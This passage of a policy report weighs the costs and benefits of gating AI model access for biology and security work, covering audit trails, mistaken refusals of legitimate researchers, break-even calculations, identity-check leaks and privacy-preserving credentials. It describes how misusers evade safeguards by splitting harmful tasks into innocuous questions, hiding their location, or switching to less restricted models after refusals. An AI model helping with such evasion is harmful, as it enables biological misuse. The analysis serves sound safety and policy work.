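*Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organization RAND, proposes that design tools attach to each sequence a reliable history of how the user arrived at it. Each entry in the history would contain a short code computed from the previous entry, so if someone changed an old entry, the code in the next one would no longer match. A key locked inside the computer's hardware would sign the entries, and a log that allows additions but no deletions would store evidence of them. A company asked to make the DNA could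 check the history first.

This would make it hard to rewrite the history later, but it wouldn't stop someone from stating a false purpose at the start. An attacker could also use a design tool that keeps no records. Berke and colleagues recommend that DNA companies begin with a voluntary trial. During such a trial, a company could learn very little from a missing record, because most honest customers wouldn't have one either.

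Berke and colleagues consider the technology mature. They expect the main difficulties to be that nobody is set up to run the shared system, that the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and that institutions have little capacity to read the records and act on them. They want policymakers to work out who would govern the system before anyone spends more on the technology.

### What an institution can vouch for

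Unlike Joanna, the invented penetration tester, a biologist often has a committee that has already examined her work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes the minutes of one such committee at the National Cancer Institute in Frederick. In April 2026, according to NIH (2026), the committee told one applicant to state that all the work in a section of the plan would be done inside a safety cabinet and at biosafety level 2, the second of four levels. It looked for dual-use and pandemic risks and found none, prescribed staff training, and approved the project by ten votes to none.

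A developer could ask an applicant for a record like this. It comes from people who know the science and have questioned the plan, so it is much better evidence than the applicant's own statement of intended use. It is also hard for an outsider to get, because an impostor would have to deceive an institution or steal the identity of someone who works there.

But the committee approves experiments, and a developer needs to know what somebody will ask a model. NIH says its draft biosafety policy covers research "in laboratory settings", so a scientist who only designs sequences on a computer might never need the committee's approval. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes a newer federal policy that prohibits two broad categories of high-risk research, but that policy applies to government-funded research.

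Oversight is also uneven. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no general federal laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties outside the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain germs and toxins. Other laws, guidance and self-governance covered the rest. A letter from a biosafety committee can therefore mean quite different things at two institutions, and a developer in California would have difficulty judging a committee in another country.

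Sometimes the institution itself is the concern. In September 2026, Anthropic described five worrying cases of biological research with Claude. In one, a user wanted help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* reports that the application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military facility. A call to the institution might have confirmed every detail of the applicant's job, but a government that runs a secret weapons program can also give its scientists real posts and a real biosafety committee.

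Edward You, who worked on biosecurity at the FBI, helped write the 2010 federal guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA, which told them to ask what people were ordering and with what intent. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he writes that the group drafting the guidance had more expertise on dangerous sequences and did much less about intent, which required understanding human behavior. If he did it again, he would invite people who understand logistics and customer-vendor relationships. AI developers could learn from this, since a biologist on the review team can judge whether an experiment makes sense but may not notice that the customer is behaving oddly.

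### Why mistakes in biology are different

If a developer approves a malicious penetration tester, the damage can be severe, but victims can usually restore their computers from backups and fix the flaw the attacker used. Nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread, and investigators may struggle to trace its source. Developers therefore have a good reason to accept more mistaken refusals of legitimate users in biology than in security.

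The developer has more time to respond to misuse in biology than in cybersecurity. A hacker can use a working exploit within minutes, whereas someone with a plan for a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and perhaps months of laboratory work. If monitoring catches him a week late, the police may still be able to stop him. But most of that work happens where the developer can't see it, and he may stop using the account as soon as he has his answers.

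Intent is also hard to judge from the requests themselves. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says people rarely ask directly for a biological weapon. They ask for specialized help with one step at a time, and vaccine research involves many of the same steps. In one 30-day review, Anthropic found about 35 separate cases of worrying research, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic cảnh báo nguy cơ AI bị lợi dụng*. It blocked the accounts involved but said it could not establish harmful intent with certainty in every case, so some of the people it blocked may have had honest purposes.

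Leong mentions that Anthropic limited some suspicious accounts to older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. This restricts an honest scientist less than a ban would, while giving an attacker less help than the newest model could. Anthropic also chose not to name the scientists or their institutions, because publicity could damage legitimate research.

### Refusals, delays and paperwork

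pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a quick backlash from AI researchers when Fable 5 came out and sent questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial. These accounts show that the problem is real, but they don't show how many researchers it affects or how much time they lose.

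Anthropic's 85% figure suggests that around 15% of biology questions still triggered a fallback after the update, assuming Fable 5 blocked nearly every biology question at launch and people kept asking the same things. That average is a poor guide to how often professional researchers trigger a fallback. If 100 of every 1,000 biology questions come from professional researchers, all 100 could be among the 150 that still trigger one. Wybitul's estimate of affected queries has the same weakness.

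Scientists in other fields probably lose very little. Anthropic tested Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes gaps like this to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene, so the safeguards lowered Fable's score by less than one percentage point on this mix of tasks, though a toxicologist would see a much larger gap.

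In security, Anthropic says it is still trying to reduce false positives for people who write secure code. Anyone can use its public models to review code, patch known problems, sort through security alerts and look for flaws in source code they own, according to Help Net Security. That may be enough for a software company, but a penetration tester needs more, and she may wait weeks for Anthropic to review her firm's application. If the review takes four weeks and she loses five hours of work each week, she loses 20 hours in total. She also loses the contract if a client won't wait and hires an approved competitor.

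Abandoned projects are the hardest effect of gating to count. A scientist who gives up on an idea after two refusals doesn't apply for access, so the developer has no record of her. People who complain in public may also be unrepresentative, since those with little at stake will switch to another model. A developer could learn more by asking a random sample of biologists how many of their requests it had blocked, how long they spent working around the blocks, and what they gave up on. Including people who had never applied for access would matter most.

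### Who gets left out

Marek, a hypothetical virologist, has left his university to start a two-person company that develops vaccines. He can't get Anthropic's support for scientists because he isn't at an academic or nonprofit institution. He can apply to OpenAI as an organization, but he would have trouble attesting to insider controls, such as OpenAI's example of separating duties between privileged staff, because he has only one colleague. Institutions request an application for OpenAI's special access program through their account representative, and he doesn't have one. A large drug company has a compliance department that can fill in these forms.

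Amateurs and independent researchers have even less proof that their work is legitimate. It may be reasonable to be strict with them, because someone who works alone has nobody nearby to notice what they are doing. But students, community laboratories and retired scientists also work outside institutions, and very few of them are dangerous.

Location can exclude researchers regardless of their credentials. Anthropic blocks access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among other countries, according to Tom's Hardware. A scientist in a blocked country must hide her location to use Claude for legitimate work, which makes her look like an attacker. One of the five cases in Anthropic's September report involved a researcher outside the United States who was studying how avian flu adapts to mammals. He used a random username, a private email service and a rented server. Anthropic had good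 reason to be suspicious, but a harmless scientist in a blocked country might have done the same.

Governments can also suddenly change who is eligible. In 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 temporarily because of US export controls. When the government approved its return, Anthropic restored it to a set of US organizations. A foreign laboratory that relied on the model could not have regained access by improving its application.

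### The case against gating

The most direct criticism comes from a biologist's essay discussed in *anthropic please dont ruin bio* (2026). The biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so Anthropic has to show that AI in biology has an unusually bad balance of harms and benefits. The biologist also calls parts of BioMysteryBench, one of Anthropic's public biology benchmarks, "comically sloppy" because they misidentify species and contaminants, and predicts that Anthropic's warnings will lead to restrictions on legitimate researchers, as its earlier warnings about AI led to export controls.

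The errors in the benchmark are a fair reason to want outsiders to check Anthropic's claims about danger. They don't show whether those claims overstate or understate the danger, because a faulty question can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

The biologist's other main argument is that slow experiments, not a shortage of thinking, hold biology back. If so, a model can't help an attacker very much, because he still has to do the experiments, but scientists also lose less when they can't use it. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 could speed up some parts of drug design tenfold. Suppose this cuts one step from ten weeks to one in a ten-year project. A company without the model would finish about 2% later. The argument favors open access only if experiments hold attackers back more than they hold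 back scientists. They may, since attackers have worse laboratories, but a novice who can't get an experiment to work may also gain more from good advice than an expert would.

Gating also favors large organizations, including the developer. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic has built its own biology laboratory and intends to run drug programs. It also cites media reports that Anthropic bought the startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. Anthropic says the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery. But a small biotechnology company may still have to ask a potential competitor for permission to use the best model, and explain its research plans in the application. That gives applicants a reason to want an independent body to handle appeals, although it doesn't show that Anthropic has ever turned away a rival.

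Delays could matter most in an emergency. If a team wants to develop a vaccine in 100 days and spends the first 14 waiting for approval, it has lost 14% of its time. Rosalind Biodefense avoids this for its members, who have access before an outbreak starts. It doesn't help a laboratory that turns out to have the right expertise but never joined.

### The developers' reply

Anthropic replies that the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months, until it had better safeguards. The broad block let programmers, lawyers and everyone else use the model in the meantime, and biologists could still use the older one. If that is right, Wybitul's point that unlocking refused answers leaves no legitimate user worse off would apply to biologists too.

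This is a good argument if the danger is real, and Anthropic was not alone in seeing one. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* notes that Anthropic relaxed its safeguards around the time that scientists used AI to design working viruses. But the argument assumes that refusing everyone was the only safe alternative. Two months later, Anthropic removed about 85% of the fallbacks and reported that the new classifier still generally caught the dangerous requests. Most of the requests blocked at launch must therefore have been fairly harmless. Biologists had them refused so that other customers could use the model sooner.

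A company outside the program can also be worse off than if the model didn't exist. If Marek's competitors get Mythos and he doesn't, they may finish their vaccine first and take his investors, even though his own tools are as good as they were last year.

### A break-even calculation

A safety case can weigh these costs by asking how much gating would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose that *N* researchers each lose *t* hours a year, that an hour is worth *w*, and that gating prevents a harm of size *D* with some probability. Gating breaks even when it cuts the yearly chance of the harm by

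Δ*p* = *N* × *t* × *w* / *D*

As an invented example, suppose gating takes 20,000 researchers ten hours each per year, and their time is worth $100 an hour. Gating then costs $20 million a year. If the misuse it is meant to prevent would cause $10 billion in harm, gating has to cut the yearly chance of that misuse by at least 0.2 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 0.8%, to justify its cost.

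The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Yearly cost | Size of the harm | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $10 billion | 0.2 |
| Each researcher loses 50 hours | $100 million | $10 billion | 1 |
| One researcher in 100 also abandons a project worth $500,000 | $120 million | $10 billion | 1.2 |
| The harm is a pandemic that kills a million people, at $10 million per life | $20 million | $10 trillion | 0.0002 |

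In the last row, gating is worthwhile if it prevents one such pandemic every 500,000 years. Someone who thinks mainly about pandemics will therefore accept almost any paperwork, unlike someone who also considers abandoned projects and smaller attacks. The same lost hours are much harder to justify in security, where a single attack rarely does as much damage as a pandemic.

The calculation can also help judge a single change. If all $20 million came from fallbacks, and cutting them by 85% also cut the cost by 85%, Anthropic's August update would have saved $17 million a year. The update would have been worthwhile if it raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm by less than 0.17 percentage points.

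### What the calculation leaves out

Lost hours may be a small part of the cost of gating. Suppose there is a 10% chance that gating delays a new drug by a month, and that the drug would save 1,000 lives a year. The expected loss is about 8.3 lives, or $83 million at $10 million per life, which is four times the cost of the lost hours. Similarly, if a software patch would prevent $100 million of damage a year, each week of delay costs nearly $2 million.

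Gating can also make an attack more damaging by slowing vaccine research. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion outbreak from 1% to 0.7% but raises the damage from an outbreak by 10%. Expected damage then falls from $100 million a year to $77 million, whereas it would fall to $70 million if vaccine research were unaffected. After subtracting the $20 million of lost time, gating is worth only $3 million a year, and a slightly larger effect on vaccines would make it harmful.

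The total cost also doesn't show how the burden is spread among researchers. The $20 million could mean that 20,000 researchers each lose ten hours, which most would barely notice, or that 1,000 of them each lose 200 hours, about five weeks of full-time work, while the rest lose nothing. If those 1,000 are mostly at small companies and in poorer countries, the developer has made the field less equal as well as slower. It could reduce this effect by helping researchers apply, or by letting a university or trade association vouch for people who lack the paperwork.

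The greatest difficulty is that nobody can measure the reduction in risk. If the yearly chance of an attack falls from 1% to 0.8%, the average wait for one rises from 100 years to 125, so no developer will ever see the difference in its records. Two reasonable experts could put the reduction at 0.02 and 2 percentage points, which would put the yearly benefit at $2 million and $200 million respectively.

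Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse among the roughly 50,000 contractors on feedback platforms that ran without biology classifiers, and critics of gating could reasonably cite this. But even if Anthropic's search would have caught every case, finding none among 50,000 people is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 17,000. At that rate, a group of 20,000 researchers would contain about one misuser on average. The contractors were also mostly doing assigned tasks, on models less capable than the newest ones.

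A developer can't remove this uncertainty, but it can state the figure it relies on, for example "We believe that gating cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm by at least 0.2 percentage points." Outside experts can then dispute the estimate, which they can't do if the developer says only that it takes a cautious approach.

### How open-weight models change the value of gating

All of these figures rest on the assumption that an attacker who fails the checks can't get similar help elsewhere, for instance from an open-weight model. Developers of such models can leave dangerous biology out of the training data, but a determined group could try to add it through further training.

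The value of gating therefore depends on the lag between a restricted model's release and the arrival of an open-weight model that is equally useful for the same harmful task. Suppose gating cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm by 0.4 percentage points a year until such a model arrives, and three-quarters of attackers then switch to it. Gating would keep only a quarter of its effect but would still cost researchers $20 million a year.

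| Lag | Reduction in the first year, in percentage points | Benefit in the first year | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.4 | $40 million | $20 million |
| 6 months | 0.25 | $25 million | $5 million |
| 3 months | 0.175 | $17.5 million | −$2.5 million |

Researchers can use the open-weight model too, which lowers the cost of gating. If half of them switched as soon as it appeared, after a three-month lag, the first-year cost would fall to $12.5 million and gating would be worthwhile again. But some researchers can't switch. A hospital, which has more rules to follow than an attacker does, may not allow a model that its security staff haven't approved, and a small laboratory may not own the chips to run a large one.

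An estimate of how far an open-weight model lags on general benchmarks is only a starting point. The model could be a year behind in programming but equal in virology, or the reverse if its makers removed virology from the training data. The developer needs to compare the models on the specific tasks it is withholding, and to test the open-weight model after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

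A restricted model can lose its lead quickly. On the protein design test, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, while the company's restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Anthropic offers Opus 5.5 to the public with safeguards on, so the release didn't give the capability away. But if a company's ordinary models can overtake its restricted ones, a competitor's open-weight model may eventually do the same.

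Attackers can also use a weaker model instead of waiting for an equal one. According to Leong, the user who wanted help with the chikungunya application turned to less restricted models after Claude refused. For someone like him, gating removes only the advantage of the best model over the best one he can still use. Fable 5's fallback also removes only this advantage, because Opus 5 still answers.

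A short lag between restricted and open-weight models is a reason to review restrictions often. Each new model has abilities that no open-weight model can match at first, so gating them can be worthwhile even if each stays exclusive for only a few months. Vaccine developers and security teams with access can use that time to prepare before everyone has it. But when an open-weight model catches up on a task, the developer should consider unlocking that task for everybody, because otherwise Marek still has to fill in forms for help that an attacker can download.

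## The Discord identity leak and credentials that reveal less

Besides filling in forms, Marek has to let a company photograph his passport and perhaps scan his face. Like anyone who goes through an identity check, he then has to trust the company to protect the copies. If someone steals them, he can't change his face or date of birth as he could a password.

### What the attackers took from Discord

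In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attacker had accessed its customer service data through an outside contractor and wanted a ransom. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the attacker may have obtained photos of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users. The attacker may also have taken names, email addresses, IP addresses, messages to support staff and the last four digits of payment cards, but not passwords.

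The hackers claimed to have more than two million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. That would be nearly 30 photos for each of the 70,000 users Discord counted, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. Discord named the contractor as 5CA, which denied that anyone had hacked its systems or that it had handled IDs for Discord.

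The photos came from appeals, in which users who disagreed with a decision about their age could send in an ID for a support worker to look at. Biometric Update points out that the company that ran Discord's automated age checks was not the source of the leak. A service that deletes every document right after an automated check can therefore still build up a large collection from people who dispute the result.

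Anthropic also uses identity checks for appeals. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the checks in the company's July 2026 privacy policy applied to a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned. Anthropic keeps the images on the systems of its contractor, Persona, where Anthropic's staff view them when reviewing an appeal. This avoids a second copy in a support queue, although a thief who took over a reviewer's account might still see the images.

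A leak can also weaken other companies' checks, because an impostor can use a photo of a stolen ID to apply elsewhere. The photo alone shouldn't satisfy OpenAI or Anthropic, since both require the physical document and may ask for a live selfie, but some services require less.

### What Persona and the developers keep

Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy*, dated April 2026, lists what the company may collect for an identity check. Besides an ID, a selfie and a face scan, Persona may collect details of the person's device and infer a rough location from the IP address. It may also compare the person's details with government registries, credit bureaus, phone companies and public social media. The list covers all of Persona's customers, so any one check may involve much less. Persona says it doesn't sell the data or train AI models on it.

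How long Persona keeps the data depends on the purpose of the check and on its customer's instructions.

| Check | How long Persona keeps the data |
|---|---|
| Age, by default | Deletes it as soon as there is a result |
| Age, for ChatGPT | Deletes the ID or selfie within seven days |
| Identity, in general | Destroys face scans after the check or within three years of the person's last interaction with Persona, as the customer instructs, unless the law requires longer |

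The ChatGPT figure comes from OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, which adds that OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never the ID. That promise covers age checks and may not apply to the checks for Daybreak. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* gives no retention period for identity checks.

Anthropic says it sets the rules for how long Persona keeps its users' data. Its privacy policy says only that it keeps personal data for as long as reasonably necessary, with no specific period for IDs, selfies or face scans, according to CyberInsider.

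The longer a developer keeps identity documents, the more of them a thief can steal at once. If a developer checks 100,000 people a year (an invented figure) and keeps their documents for three years, a break-in could expose 300,000 people. Deleting each person's documents after seven days would reduce that number to about 1,900.

But a developer that deletes everything can't enforce a ban, because a banned user could come back with the same passport and nothing on file would match it. To recognize him, the developer has to keep something like a hash of his passport number, which is a short code that is easy to compute from the number but hard to turn back into it. Passport numbers are short enough that a thief could compute the hash of every possible one, so the developer would have to mix in a secret key and store it elsewhere. The ban would also lapse when the user renewed his passport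 and got a new number. A face scan would still identify him after that, but it is the most sensitive data the developer could keep.

### Disputes over Persona and Anthropic

In February 2026, security researchers found readable source code for Persona's website on a test server. The nearly 2,500 files described features for comparing faces with watchlists and screening people against lists of politically exposed persons, according to Gioino (2026). Persona later told Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269 checks it can perform and that it doesn't work with any federal agency.

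Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, gave the company's side in *Post-incident review*. An engineer had set up the server on February 4 without turning off a debugging feature that makes website code easier to read. Persona heard about the researchers' post on February 16 and took the server down 24 minutes later. Harris says the server held no customer data, and that browsers download the same code, in a less readable form, whenever somebody uses Persona. He concedes that the company had no clear policy on the feature and no automatic way to detect it.

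By Persona's own account, nobody's passport leaked, which would make the comparison with Discord unfair. Harris writes that he disagrees with only some of the researchers' descriptions. Still, outsiders had to tell Persona about a mistake that had been public for 12 days. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, so a serious breach there could expose customers of both.

Some Claude users also objected to Persona because Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Discord users had raised the same concern earlier, and Persona's chief operating officer said then that Thiel had no role in the company's operations, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*.

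A lawsuit against Anthropic concerns retention more directly. José Enrique Ortiz Colón says the company made him upload his driver's license to get back into his account and then took his picture with his device's camera, according to Sostav's *Claude обвинили в незаконном сборе биометрических данных пользователей*. In a proposed class action, he claims that Anthropic broke an Illinois law by not telling users in writing how long it would keep their face scans (Hanson, 2026, *Anthropic Hit With BIPA Suit Over Facial Data Disclosures*). No court has ruled on the claim. Anthropic could avoid this kind of complaint fairly easily in future by publishing a retention period for face scans.

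### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on credentials that would let a service check a fact about someone without collecting documents. Suppose a model answers questions about viral surface proteins only for people with a biosafety certificate, as Wybitul proposes. Marek could prove in five steps that he has one.

1. A biosafety body, the issuer, checks Marek's passport and training in person.

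2. The issuer writes a statement with his name, his date of birth, his certificate and an expiry date. The statement also includes a secret number, *x*, which Marek's phone generated and which the issuer can sign without seeing.

3. The issuer signs the statement with its private key and sends it to his phone. Changing even one letter would make the signature invalid.

4. When Marek signs up with the AI developer, the developer asks for proof of a current certificate and sends a fresh random number so that nobody can reuse an old proof.

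5. His phone replies with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that it holds a statement with a valid signature and a current certificate but reveals neither the statement nor the signature. The developer checks the proof with the issuer's public key.

The developer learns only that the user has a certificate, so it holds no copy of a passport that could leak. It doesn't contact the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn that Marek uses the model. The issuer still has to check his documents, so it holds the sensitive records instead of the developer. But a university or a passport office usually has such records already, whereas an AI developer would be making a new copy.

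### One pseudonym for each service

A proof that reveals nothing else has an obvious problem. Marek could sign up a hundred times, and the developer would see a hundred people with certificates. To prevent this, his phone can compute a pseudonym for each service from his secret number:

*P* = *H*(service)ˣ

Here *H* turns the service's name into an element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work back from *P* to *x*. His phone also proves that the *x* in the pseudonym is the one the issuer signed. If he returns to the same developer, he gets the same *P*, so the developer can recognize him and enforce a ban. Another developer sees a different *P*, and the two companies can't tell that they have the same customer.

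In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and elsewhere applied this idea to proving that someone is human. They required that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link the person's activity across services, even if the services and the issuer work together. They mainly wanted to help websites limit bots and fake accounts without asking everybody for a passport.

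They also want several issuers, so that no single government or company decides who counts as a person online. This loosens the limit on accounts, since a person who can get a credential from each of five issuers can open five accounts with a developer that accepts them all. The novice in the invented ban example needed 200 requests and lost an account after every ten, so five accounts would get him only 50 requests. He would have to borrow or buy other people's credentials to finish.

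Lost phones are harder to handle. If the issuer signs a new secret number, Marek gets a new pseudonym everywhere and escapes any ban on the old one. If the issuer keeps a copy of the secret so it can restore the old number, it can also compute his pseudonyms and track him across the internet. A compromise is to allow one replacement every year or two, which limits how often a banned user can start again.

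### The European wallet

The European Union is preparing the largest test of digital credentials. Its 2024 digital identity regulation requires every member state to offer at least one wallet by late December 2026. A wallet is an app in which people can store an ID, a driver's license or a professional qualification. Germany planned to launch its wallet in January 2027. Banks and some other businesses don't have to accept wallets until a year after the December 2026 deadline.

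The wallet can reveal one fact at a time with a simpler method than a zero-knowledge proof. The issuer attaches a random number to each fact, hashes each pair and signs the list of hashes. To prove that he has a certificate, Marek reveals that fact and its random number. The developer hashes the two together and finds the result on the signed list. Marek's name stays hidden because the developer sees only a hash of it.

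The signature looks the same every time, so services can use it like a serial number to track the user. Carsten Baum, Olivier Blazy, Jan Camenisch and colleagues warned about this in *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity's ARF* (2024) and recommended anonymous credentials instead. Issuers can reduce the problem by giving each wallet a batch of single-use copies. Two services then can't match a user by comparing signatures, but an issuer that kept a record of the copies could still work with a service to identify the user. In *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024), Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google showed that a phone can instead give a zero-knowledge proof that it holds an ordinary signature, without revealing it.

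For now, wallets don't help much with access to AI models, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reject digital IDs, including mobile driver's licenses. Rejecting a picture of a license on a phone screen makes sense, because it is easy to fake. But a signed credential would be much harder to forge than a photograph of a passport, which both companies accept.

European law could also make the wallet harder to use in trusted-access programs. A service that accepts the wallet cannot refuse a pseudonym unless the law requires identification. If no law requires a developer to identify penetration testers, the developer may have to collect their names some other way.

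### Paying for a model anonymously

Credentials can also hide which requests come from the same customer. In *ZK API Usage Credits* (2026), Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin propose this for language models. A user makes one deposit, then sends requests that the developer can't link to the deposit or to each other. The deposit limits how many requests the user can make. A $100 deposit, at a maximum price of $1 per request, would give a user 100 numbered tickets, plus any refunds for requests that cost less.

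Because the requests are anonymous, the developer needs some way to stop a user from spending a ticket twice. Let *k* be the user's secret and let *a* be a number that the user's software computes from *k* and the ticket number. For a request whose hash is *h*, the software sends

*y* = *k* + *a* × *h*

along with a proof that it followed the rules. This is one point on a straight line, and one point doesn't determine a line, so the developer learns nothing about *k*. If the user spends the same ticket on a second request, the developer has two points on the same line. It can then calculate *k* and take the deposit.

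An honest user stays anonymous, and no official has to decide when to expose a cheat. But this works only for offenses that a formula can recognize, and nobody can write one that reveals *k* when somebody plans to poison a water supply. Crapis and Buterin therefore add a second deposit that the developer can destroy if a user breaks its usage policy. The developer can't keep the money, so it has no financial reason to impose this fine unfairly.

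A fine is weaker than a ban against someone who can afford to pay it. Brown and colleagues proposed a defense against users who split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions, but it fails when requests are unlinkable, because the developer can't tell which questions came from the same person. Limiting the number of requests doesn't make up for this, since a user with 100 tickets may need only 30 good answers. The design suits a model that would be safe to offer to strangers anyway, but it would be a poor choice for one that helps approved biologists with dangerous viruses.

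### Comparing documents with credentials

Neither approach meets all the needs of a developer that relies on customer checks to argue that misuse risk is low.

| What the argument needs | Identity documents | Credentials with a pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| A real person | A photo ID and a live selfie | As good as the issuer's check |
| A qualification | The developer has to confirm it with whoever granted it | The issuer's signature confirms it |
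| One account per person | The developer compares documents or faces | One pseudonym per service and issuer |
| Lasting bans | Last while the developer keeps enough data to recognize the person | Last until the person gets a new secret number |
| Revocation | The developer has to check again | The credential expires, or the issuer lists it as withdrawn |
| Investigation after harm | A name on file | No name, unless the design allows disclosure |
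| Resistance to lending | Weak after approval | Weak, unless lending costs the owner something |

Credentials are most clearly better than document checks for verifying qualifications. Suppose Marek loses his biosafety certificate for misconduct in March. A developer that checked his papers in January and renews approvals yearly won't find out for ten months. If his phone has to fetch a new credential every week, and the developer asks for a current one at each login, his access ends within seven days.

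These credentials can also make some bans more private. *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials*, a 2007 paper by Patrick Tsang, Man Ho Au, Apu Kapadia and Sean Smith, describes a service that sees no lasting pseudonym. Each visit leaves a one-time ticket. The service lists the tickets from abusive visits, and every later visitor proves that none of the listed tickets came from them. The computation for each login grows with the list, so a list of 10,000 tickets requires about 10,000 times as much as a list of one. As with the anonymous payments, the service couldn't follow a user's requests from one visit to the next.

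Lending is hard to prevent with either approach. A phone can require a scan of its owner's face before each proof, but the owner can unlock it for a friend. Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya suggested a deterrent in 2001. If all of Marek's credentials depend on the same secret, he can't lend his biosafety certificate without also lending his driver's license and bank login. That would deter most professionals, but it would do little to stop someone with an empty bank account who needs the money.

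### Real people with bad intentions

A personhood credential shows that one person is behind an account, but people carry out most of the misuse that developers worry about. The operators of GTG-1002 were people, and so were the ransomware negotiators who themselves attacked companies. If 95% of legitimate applicants and 95% of malicious ones can get the credential, its likelihood ratio is one, and the developer learns nothing about an applicant's intentions from it.

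It does help enforce bans. A biosafety credential also screens out most malicious people, because they don't have one, but it doesn't help detect a qualified biologist who means harm.

Anonymity can also remove protection the developer had before. If a developer discovers that user *P* is designing a pathogen, it can close the account, but it can't tell the police who the user is, and the user may continue with another company's model. The reports to the authorities in the Clymer safety case and the prosecutions Redwood wanted would achieve little if the developer knew the user only as *P*. A payment card or an IP address might still identify the user, though someone planning a serious crime has good reason to hide both.

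### Revealing an identity under set rules

Some designs try to keep customers anonymous until there is evidence of serious harm. The 2001 paper by Camenisch and Lysyanskaya includes an option for this. When Marek signs up, his phone encrypts his name so that only a third party, the opener, can read it. The phone also proves that the encrypted name is the one the issuer signed, so he can't put in somebody else's. The developer stores the encrypted name but can't read it. If the developer later finds that Marek is planning an attack, it takes the evidence to the opener, which decrypts the name if it decides the case meets the rules.

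Supporters of credentials that reveal less can point to the Discord leak. With these credentials, someone who broke into a developer's systems would get encrypted names but no passports. Investigators could still identify a suspect, which gives users who know this a reason to behave. The developer also couldn't look up a customer out of curiosity or irritation with a journalist.

The opener becomes an attractive target, but the designers can divide its key among several organizations. Suppose five organizations each hold part of the key, and any three together can open a name. If each has a 2% chance per year of losing its part to a thief, the chance that a thief gets three parts in a year is about one in 13,000, compared with one in 50 for a single opener. That assumes the five fail independently. If they all run the same software or answer to the same government, a single software flaw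 or government order could expose enough parts to open a name.

Critics doubt that the rules would hold. The best-known version of this argument is in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and colleagues, about proposals to give police access to encrypted messages. *Keys Under Doormats* argued that such access makes systems more complicated and so less secure, concentrates risk in whoever holds the keys, and raises the question of which countries get to use it. All three points apply to an opener. A government could begin by demanding the names of people who asked about bioweapons and later demand the names of people who asked about abortion or protests. Users would have no technical protection, because the system is designed to be able to reveal every name.

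In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), Buterin argues that a one-per-person credential is risky even without an opener, because a government or an employer can force people to hand over their secret and so reveal all of their accounts. He prefers a mix of identity systems, none of which everyone has to use, though this gives up a strict limit of one account per person and so weakens bans.

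If every alert were enough to open a name, about 60 honest customers would lose their anonymity for each malicious one in the earlier example of behavioral monitoring. The developer could instead suspend the account, ask the user to explain under the same pseudonym, and go to the opener only if a reviewer still believed a serious crime was likely.

Revealing a name also takes time. A panel that needs three days to decide would be far too slow to stop someone from breaking into a hospital's computers, but it might be quick enough to stop someone who still has months of laboratory work ahead. And the name belongs to the person the issuer checked, so if Marek had lent his phone to a stranger, the police would go to Marek.
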